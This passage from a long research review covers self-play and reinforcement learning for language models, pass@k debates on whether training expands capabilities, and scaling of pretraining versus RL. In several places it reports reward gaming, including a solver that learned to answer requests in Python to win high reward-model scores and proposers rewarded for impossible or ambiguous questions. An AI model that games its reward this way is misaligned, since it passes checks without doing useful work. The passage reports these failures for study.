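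The Guide still depends on human judgement. During a long trial run, the researchers read the new theorems, identified flaws and refined the Guide's instructions to give lower scores to theorems that had them. They also trained it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini so it would answer in the right format. They expect a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a good stepping stone may change as the solver improves.

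### Self-play theorem proving and its theory

Dong and Ma introduced an earlier system of this kind, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), in 2025. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), its proposer writes theorems just beyond the solver's ability, and the solver trains by expert iteration on these and the original training theorems. STP starts from theorems the solver has already proved, whereas Self-Guided Self-Play works back from theorems it has yet to prove. In Bailey and colleagues' tests, Self-Guided Self-Play overtook STP after about a million attempts.

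STP includes filters against inelegant theorems, but its output could still become narrow. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that its new theorems tended to cluster around a few topics, even when the starting theorems were varied, and that training could be unstable.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) explains how a proposer can keep making progress and still produce little of value. It treats theorems as points in a network, where a line connects two theorems if each solver of a given type would have nearly the same success rate on both. A simple proposer starts from theorems in the current training set and moves at random to neighbouring ones, and the solver then trains on those.

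Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if training works well enough, the proposer can find a theorem's neighbours efficiently, and at least a fixed share of the connections from any finite group of theorems lead outside the group. The last condition fails if mathematics consists of tight clusters with few links between them, and a random walk may then stay in one cluster for a long time.

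A solver can prove more theorems without gaining broader ability, since it could keep learning variations on the same arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within $\tau$ steps of something the solver can prove. Two solvers might each prove six theorems, but the one whose six are spread over two clusters has more theorems within $\tau$ steps. Their improved proposer chooses neighbours that increase this spread. This could discourage the long "or" statements in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, which add many theorems but few new ideas.

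### Problems without a proof checker

Outside formal mathematics and programming, the proposer also has to supply some way of judging the answers. R-Zero uses a vote among the solver's own answers. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives its proposer's reward as

$$r=1-2\left|m-\tfrac12\right|$$

where $m$ is the probability of the solver's most common answer. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree, 0.5 when three-quarters agree and 0 when they all do. The most common answer also becomes the label on which the solver trains. The proposer therefore earns most from questions that divide the solver, and on those questions the label is more likely to be wrong. An ambiguous question can divide the solver just as well as a difficult one.

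In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write requests as the proposer and respond to them as the solver. A reward model, a neural network trained to score how good an answer is, scored the responses. The solver earned this score, and the proposer earned the negative of the average score. This scheme rewards the proposer for writing impossible requests. After 1,000 updates, it was asking for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank.

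Some runs degenerated completely. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, which scored highly even when it was clearly unhelpful. Kuba and colleagues added a second score to the reward for both roles. A frozen copy of the original model rated the clarity of the request and the quality of the response, so writing nonsense was no longer rewarded. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

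The trained model, which started as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, won 40.6% of comparisons with the original on an instruction-following test. A model trained on an existing set of requests won 40.9%. These gains were modest, since an identical model would win about a third of comparisons, with the rest split between losses and ties. A later version of *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* also reports improvements in mathematics and coding.

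### Bringing in outside material

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model as proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. Because the correct answer comes from the document, the system doesn't need a vote or a program to determine it, and errors in the model's own beliefs are less likely to build up.

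If the solver's solve rate is $p$, the variance of its results is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. The reward for a valid question is

$$r=\exp\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p)-0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

SPICE gives the highest reward to questions in the middle of the difficulty range. A question earns 1 if it is solved in four of eight attempts, 0.82 if it is solved in two or six, and 0.37 if it is solved in one or seven. Absolute Zero's proposer would instead earn more for harder questions, with 0.5 for four successes and 0.875 for one.

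Training raised average scores in mathematics and general reasoning by 5.7 to 11.9 points across four base models, more than R-Zero or Absolute Zero did in the researchers' own comparison. Liu and colleagues also tested each role separately by holding the other fixed at a version saved after 200 updates. The fixed solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% when it faced questions from later proposers. Later solvers raised the success rate on the fixed proposer's questions from 55% to 85%. These tests are better evidence that both roles improved than a steady solve rate would be, since a solve rate between two changing players can stay level whether or not they improve.

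*SCOPE* (2026) extends the method to open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer. The proposer and a judge read a document and write a task with marking criteria. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the missing material. If the task gave away all the criteria, or the solver could meet them from memory, the solver would learn nothing from the document.

In *SPADE*, Liu and colleagues use hints to measure whether each environment the model writes, such as a small game, is worthwhile. The solver attempts each environment with and without a hint from the proposer, and the proposer's reward is the difference between the solver's average scores. If the solver averages 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without, the reward is 0.6. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint can't help, or if the solver has already mastered it. A guessing game whose hint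 is the answer would still get a high reward, so other checks are still needed.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE averaged 5.3 points higher on eight benchmarks than the best method that used a fixed set of environments. It also raised the model's score on one software tool-use test by 13.9 points. Liu and colleagues found that the proposer needed documents to draw on as well as a memory of its earlier environments.

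These systems fit the argument in the paper on learnable information gain. Liu and colleagues point out that when one model proposes, solves and checks, all its training data come from the same weights. The gap in difficulty between solving and checking will therefore eventually run out unless something else changes. They set out three requirements for continued progress:

- Gains in solving must carry over to proposing and checking, so that the tasks keep up with the solver.
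- The model needs more parameters or more time to reason as the tasks become richer.
- The system must seek out new material that suits the solver's current ability.

To test the diagnosis, they estimated the epiplexity of tasks from repeated rounds of Absolute Zero-style training. The estimates fluctuated sharply instead of rising. Induction tasks contained much more learnable structure than the other two types, and tasks from a more capable proposer contained more than tasks from a weaker one. The experiments were small and didn't test a system that met all three requirements.

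### Self-play from random weights

All these language models learned from human text before they wrote their first problem. Cowsik and colleagues instead started with two randomly initialized networks, a generator that writes programs and a learner that predicts the programs' output one byte at a time.

The programs use a minimal language that can, in principle, express any computation. The program `+[.++]`, for example, adds one to a stored number, then repeatedly outputs the number and adds two, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs without errors and stops at a fixed length, so even a random generator can produce training data. Programs can also read random bytes, so one program can produce many different outputs.

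Each round mixes new programs with altered versions of successful old ones and exact repeats. The learner trains on the outputs of all these programs. The generator is trained on its rewards by reinforcement learning. It also learns to imitate the programs in the mix in proportion to their rewards, which is a form of expert iteration.

Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would fail, because it could simply insert random bytes. The reward instead measures whether a program's output would move the learner further along the path it has been following. For program $i$ with output $y_i$ in round $e$, it is

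$$r_i=\left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(y_i;\theta_e),\;P_e\odot(\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\right\rangle\right|$$

The first part is the gradient, which is how the learner's parameters $\theta$ would have to change to predict this output better. The bracket on the right is the change in the parameters since the halfway point of training so far. $P_e$ rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does. The product is large if the gradient and the parameter change point along the same line.

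Ignoring the rescaling, suppose the learner has two parameters and only the first has moved, by 3. An output with gradient (0.5, 0) earns 1.5. A random output might have gradient (0, 2), which earns nothing because the learner hasn't made lasting progress in that direction. An output that the learner already predicts perfectly also earns nothing, because its gradient is zero. This assumes that updates from real patterns accumulate over many rounds, while updates from noise cancel out.

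Cowsik and colleagues then measured how well the learner predicted real text, images, speech and music without any training on them. The loss followed a power law in the amount of computing, $C$:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Every tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor $E$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, that fraction would be about 21%. The floor remains because self-play can't supply contingent information, such as the vocabulary of English.

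Sampling programs from a fixed random distribution gave much slower progress than using the adaptive generator, although both methods could produce exactly the same programs. Among 164 million programs from the fixed distribution, the only recognisable mathematical sequences were arithmetic ones, such as the odd numbers. The adaptive generator produced a geometric sequence by round 256, and Fibonacci, quadratic and cubic sequences by round 512. With fixed sampling, each of these would probably have taken more than 53,000 rounds to appear.

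The other comparison used text generated from artificial grammars, which have nested structures like those in language. Models trained on this text predicted real text and code better than the self-play models did, but the self-play models were better on images, music and speech. A designer who knows what kind of data a model will be used on can therefore do better than this form of self-play, at least at this scale.

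The self-play models could also learn a new task from examples in their input, without further training. Given enough examples, they reversed strings and looked up paired items almost perfectly. When adding two numbers, the model first guessed common bytes and then copied earlier ones. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of the binary digits right, and by eight the upper half as well. Models trained on grammars did well at looking up paired items but poorly at most other tasks, and those trained on the fixed distribution showed little ability to learn from examples.

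The models were very small and could read only 4,096 bytes at a time. Tuning on real text and DNA also let some information about natural data influence the result. Cowsik and colleagues started from random weights to isolate the effect of self-play, and they don't propose this as a replacement for ordinary training. They haven't yet tested whether this kind of self-play would improve a large model that has already learned from text.

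## Whether training can exceed what the starting model could already do

Cowsik and colleagues' networks started with random weights, so everything they could do came from training. A language model can already solve many problems before reinforcement learning begins, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Some researchers think it mainly makes rare correct answers common, while others think it can also produce abilities that the base model lacked. If the first group is right, developers could estimate how far training will take a model by sampling the base model many times beforehand, but that estimate could be much too low if the second group is right.

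### What pass@k measures

The score on a single attempt can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect training to raise it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. For a problem with solve rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice, they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ answers would include a correct one:

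$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training then raises the solve rate to 50% on 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 is now 40% and pass@256 is 80%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

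Pass@k counts a correct answer even if nobody could pick it out from the wrong ones. In mathematics it also counts lucky guesses, which become more likely as $k$ grows.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for a limit. It compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. The table tracks Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, with another 821 held back for testing.

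| Updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The size of the drop depended on the algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six, and models trained with three of them scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model in pass@256 on the test problems. Training therefore does not always narrow what a model can solve, but none of the six algorithms clearly expanded it.

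The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their starting models. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain these results. The same pattern appeared in programming, where programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24. Such checks can miss errors. In a solution they print as a correct example, the model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and reaches the right answer because the mistakes cancel out.

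Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran the same test on Absolute Zero, in which the model writes its own problems. The trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models beat their base models at small $k$ and fell behind at large $k$. That drop was not statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that self-play narrows a model's abilities, and it provides no evidence that self-play expands them. Chae and colleagues suggest that the changing supply of problems may have helped preserve what the base model could do.

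### The support argument

A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has sampled, and it can't sample answers outside its support, so training would never reach them. Chae and colleagues apply this argument to Absolute Zero, arguing that the proposer changes which problems the solver practises, but the solver still learns only from its own attempts.

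They build on *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), whose current version is more cautious. A language model's last step turns each token's score into a probability above zero, so every possible answer has some chance of appearing. The strict form of the argument therefore rules out almost nothing.

But the same fact makes it nearly meaningless to say that an answer was "already in" the base model. A program that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a given 100-token proof with probability $10^{-500}$, and nobody would say that the program already contained the proof. A useful limit must describe what a model can produce in a realistic number of attempts.

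A model that fails a problem 8,192 times in a row could still have a true solve rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence. The tests by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues also excluded the least likely tokens, which together make up about 5% of the probability at each step. A solution that needs one of those tokens would never appear in these tests, however large $k$ was.

AlphaZero began with random play and improved far beyond it, so a policy can outgrow its starting point. Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models might differ. First, there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go, so a model writing at random would almost never earn a reward. Second, training on human text solves that problem but also keeps most of the model's later attempts close to what it would have written before reinforcement learning.

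### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. In ProRL (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, using several methods to keep its answers varied. They reported that it solved some problems the starting model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the gains came on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, while performance on other tasks levelled off.

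Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, retested the model with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They clarified the instructions and accepted more answer formats, because the starting model often gave answers that the checker couldn't read. The table shows four kinds of puzzle.

| Puzzle | One attempt: starting model | One attempt: ProRL | Most attempts tested | Starting model | ProRL |
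|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The starting model eventually solved all the dice puzzles, though a test with only a few attempts would have made them look impossible for it. Boxnet is better evidence that training expanded what the model could solve, because ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts tested. Across 3,404 questions from other benchmarks, a later version of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

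*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training has two stages. Training first concentrates on solutions that are already likely, which can narrow a model's abilities. Prolonged training then makes rare good solutions more likely, which expands those abilities. Wu and colleagues saw nearly the opposite in another model, which could solve more problems on AIME 2025 and another mathematics test partway through training than at the start, but fewer by update 300. That run may have been too short to reach the second stage.

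### Ten steps that rarely succeed together

A model may be capable of every step of a solution and still almost never produce the whole solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. It gets all ten right with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 times in a million. In 1,024 attempts, it would have a 0.6% chance of solving the problem at least once.

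| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Chance of at least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0006% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 97% |

The model can't learn from the ten-step problem at first, because every attempt fails, but it can train on shorter problems. It solves a problem that needs only three of the steps 2.7% of the time, so eight attempts have a 20% chance of producing a success. If practice on such problems makes each step 90% reliable, the model will solve the long problem about a third of the time, although it may never have solved it before. Measuring the base model's pass@1,024 on the long problem would have given almost no sign of this improvement.

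Progress on the long problem would also look sudden. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often stay unsolved for many updates and then abruptly become solvable. This may be because, as in the example, the chance of seeing a success rises slowly until the steps are fairly reliable and then climbs quickly.

Making most steps of a solution more reliable doesn't help if the model almost never finds one of the others. If training raises nine steps to a 90% success rate but the tenth still succeeds once in a million tries, the whole solution succeeds about 4 times in 10 million. Training could then produce new combinations of familiar steps and still fail to find an unfamiliar one.

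### A model whose whole history is known

It's hard to test whether training can exceed what an ordinary language model could already do, because nobody can be sure what its training text contained. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) instead trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with rules for replacing strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model first saw sequences in which each step applied a single rule, either forwards or backwards.

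During reinforcement learning, the model received a long string and had to reduce it to a particular letter. The reward checked only the format and the final letter. Answers could have at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so for those the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

The starting model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. During training, it first became more reliable at single replacements. Valid shortcuts became more common than single replacements only after about 12,500 updates. This order matches the ten-step example.

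Training only on correct responses improved results faster at first but then levelled off. A response can end with the right letter despite an invalid step, and training on the whole response teaches that step too. GRPO also uses failed attempts at the same problem, so a step that appears more often in failures than in successes becomes less likely. Xiong and colleagues had found that training only on correct responses was competitive with GRPO, so the difference may depend on the task or appear only in long runs.

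The starting model still mattered. When its early training contained few chains of consecutive reductions, it never reliably developed shortcuts. Adding more reductions without chaining them didn't help.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits written in unfamiliar symbols. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 circuits at the easiest of four difficulty levels, and 20, 6 and 4 of 40 at the harder levels. It also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required in 7 of 9 circuits, which is hard to explain as memorisation.

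These experiments are the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures a model practically never used before. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, and the starting models might have solved many of them step by step if allowed longer answers. The results therefore show that training can compress and combine known steps, but they are weaker evidence that it can find an idea the starting model lacked.

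Practice at combining steps seems to matter, as well as practice on each step. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) tested a model on unfamiliar chains of four functions. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy from 4.8% to 14.8%, while training on chains of three raised it to 42.6%. The ten-step example may therefore be too optimistic in assuming that reliable steps will combine without further practice.

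### Why training loses solutions

The goal of reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to lose the ability to solve any problem. In an idealised version that Wu and colleagues analyse, training raises the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, so pass@k can't fall. But real training uses only a few samples, and a change made for one problem also affects others, so pass@k can fall in practice.

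Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute diversity collapse to continued training on problems the model can already solve (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*). If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated solve rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already practically 100%. Raising the solve rate to 90% can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. By contrast, raising a solve rate from 0.1% to 0.2% increases pass@256 from 23% to 40%.

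Researchers followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them early in training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. A fall in pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

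In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO would have made no update on these problems, but their version made the failed answers less likely, which left more probability for answers the model hadn't produced. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on both harder tests.

Their full method concentrates training on problems where pass@k could still improve. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, it solved 19 at pass@256 (63.3%), compared with 16 for the base model (53.3%) and 14 for GRPO (46.7%). On three larger tests, it finished at most 0.4 points above the base model. These results are better evidence that developers can avoid the losses than that they can achieve large gains.

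Some lost solutions may also be recoverable. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made a model less likely to start alternative routes in arithmetic problems, but no worse at finishing them. Inserting the opening of another route into the model's failed attempts produced valid solutions 17.6% of the time. Low pass@k after training doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the underlying skill.

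### Bringing unsolved problems within reach

Training on easier problems can help a model learn to solve one that it currently never solves. Bailey and colleagues built a theorem-proving system that wrote simpler problems related to those it had not solved, and its projected limit was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The limit of one training method is therefore not necessarily the limit of the starting model.

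*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model may lack only part of a solution. The researchers took 98 mathematics problems that a model had always failed and added a simpler subproblem to each prompt. The model then solved 78 of the problems at least once, and its average accuracy rose from zero to 46.9%. However, the subproblems drew on verified solutions to the original problems, so the model had help identifying the skill it needed.

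A stronger teacher can also supply what the starting model lacks. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) selected 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. The model first learned from a teacher's solutions to these problems and then trained with GRPO. They repeated the process for three rounds. Across five starting models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) likewise used a teacher to make reinforcement learning work on problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts.

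These results show that a small amount of outside help can raise the limit, but not that a model could have raised it alone. Yue and colleagues also found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested.

Without a teacher, a model might learn to use a wider range of methods by training on its own answers before reinforcement learning. It could solve each training problem in several ways, such as working backwards or trying a simpler case first, and train on all the correct solutions. Methods it rarely used would then be more likely to appear during reinforcement learning, where the verifier could reward them and useful combinations of them. This should help most when the model already has the methods but seldom tries them. This training can't add a method that never appears in the model's correct answers.

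### What solved open problems establish

In 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Their training text therefore couldn't have contained the finished proofs, although it may have contained most of the techniques.

We can't tell from the proofs how the systems acquired this ability. A system may draw on human mathematics, reinforcement learning on earlier problems, and heavy computation on the problem itself. AlphaProof, for example, solved many more past Olympiad problems when given extra search and training at test time. With a reliable proof checker, a system can also make a huge number of attempts and keep the one that works. Its success then depends on pass@k at large $k$, where the evidence that reinforcement learning helps is weakest.

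To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to give the model as it was before that stage the same tools and computing power, and see whether it found the proof. A success would show that reinforcement learning wasn't necessary. Failures would be harder to interpret, because even after 1,000 of them, the earlier model's chance of success could still be as high as 0.3% per run. Few developers could afford enough runs at this scale to rule out such a small chance.

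## How the gains compare with those from larger models

Few developers could afford an experiment that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning in a frontier system, but every developer has to decide how to divide computing power between two kinds of training. One is pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text. In the other, the model generates, checks and learns from its own attempts. Smaller experiments and some company records give a rough idea of how much each improves a model.

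### Scaling laws for board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On each board, playing strength stayed low at first, rose by about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part of the curve, a program with twice as much training compute as its opponent wins about 70% of games. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Results on small boards, which take less compute, also predicted the results on larger ones.

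A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, and this trade-off held until there was almost no search left to remove. Because search uses compute in every game and training uses it only once, a developer who expects heavy use has good reason to train for longer.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, also measured the effect of network size, in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. They gave each program a strength $\gamma$, defined so that A beats B with probability $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$. Strength grew with the number of parameters $N$ when compute was plentiful, and with compute $C$ when the network had the best size for it:

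$$\gamma\propto N^{0.88},\qquad \gamma\propto C^{0.55}$$

Setting the two power laws equal gives $N\propto C^{0.55/0.88}\approx C^{0.63}$, so with ten times as much compute, the best network is about four times as large. By this rule, the best-known game programs had networks much too small for the compute used to train them. DeepMind could have got more out of self-play by using larger models, so here the two approaches are complements more than alternatives.

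In a 2024 paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros found games in which larger networks played worse than smaller ones. Positions from the end of these games were unusually common in the training data, and the larger networks got better at them but worse at early positions, which mattered more.

### Curves that level off

In language models, pretraining loss seems to fall towards a floor as a power law, while accuracy in reinforcement learning seems to follow an S-shaped curve and level off.

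Khatri and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU hours measuring such curves for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used the formula that Bailey and colleagues later adopted for theorem proving, with a starting score $R_0$, a ceiling $A$, a midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ and a steepness $B$. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the midpoint after 10,000 GPU hours, with $B=1$. It scores 40% at that point, 52% after 40,000 hours and 57.6% after 160,000. The distance still to go is

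$$A-R_C=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B}$$

For large $C$, this shrinks in proportion to $C^{-B}$, which is also a power law. The flattening therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning stops improving models sooner than pretraining does. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and loss has a minimum too. A ceiling well below 100% is a more serious limit, and Khatri and colleagues found that this ceiling depended on the details of the method. Calculating one part of the network with higher numerical precision raised the projected ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

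A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run of the final method predicted the second half well. The prediction was for performance on unseen problems of the same kind as the training problems, so it is little guide to performance on skills that weren't practised in training.

A larger starting model had a much higher performance ceiling than one with 8 billion parameters, and it passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining therefore affects how much a developer gains from reinforcement learning.

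### A small prover and a large one

With self-play, Bailey and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter prover overtook a 671-billion-parameter version on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems after 6.3 million attempts. It had already passed the projected limit of ordinary reinforcement learning within 80 rounds.

The small model's total includes every theorem it proved at any point during training, and it was practising on the same theorems, so the comparison doesn't show which model would do better on new ones.

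The large model had only four attempts at each theorem, or about 13,300 altogether. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating a token takes roughly five times as much compute as it does with the small model. If the two models' proofs were equally long, the small model used about 90 times as much compute to write its attempts, not counting the compute used to train on them. A developer with a fixed list of checkable problems can therefore substitute a great deal of practice for model size, but the practice can take much more compute than running the larger model.

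### Pretraining speeds up

Training larger models also produces fast gains. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, measured on a sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. Pachocki treats loss as the best single guide to progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), on the news site overfeed.news, lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to giving the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40%, and 47%, respectively.

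In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes about one at the new rate.

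The acceleration may partly be OpenAI catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing power it already had. That would make the acceleration a burst, and the new trend line a poor basis for long-range forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the test sample was small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the figures.

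Pretraining loss reflects better data and algorithms as well as model size, so the record doesn't isolate the effect of size. It doesn't fully separate the two routes either, because the products of one can improve the other. Some developers now put large amounts of model-written reasoning into pretraining text, as K2-Horizon's developers did.

### Models with the same loss

OpenAI's record is also a rough test of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December.

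Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. Kaplan agrees that loss forecasts a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. A Japanese summary of the post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capability index:

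| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, mainly through pretraining. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

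These comparisons favour reinforcement learning in two ways. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation each time someone uses them. The benchmarks in such indexes also consist largely of questions with checkable answers, the kind used in reinforcement learning. A model that learned more facts or wrote better prose might gain little on the index. OpenAI hasn't published what each stage cost, so readers can't tell from the table which route produced more improvement per dollar.

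The amount of compute used is clearer for DeepSeek. Pretraining R1-Zero's base model took about 2.66 million GPU hours. Reinforcement learning took only about 4% as many, yet raised the model's AIME score fivefold. It could achieve this with so little compute because pretraining had already supplied most of the knowledge. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) similarly describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge, later training as helping it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software as letting it apply the knowledge to tasks.

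Two capability indexes show no break to match the recent fall in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a better base model and longer reasoning are partly separate sources of ability, and progress in one need not immediately appear in the other.

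### Does self-play make sudden leaps likelier?

AlphaGo Zero reopened a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, and the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly AI might advance. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected progress to come from many teams trading small improvements.

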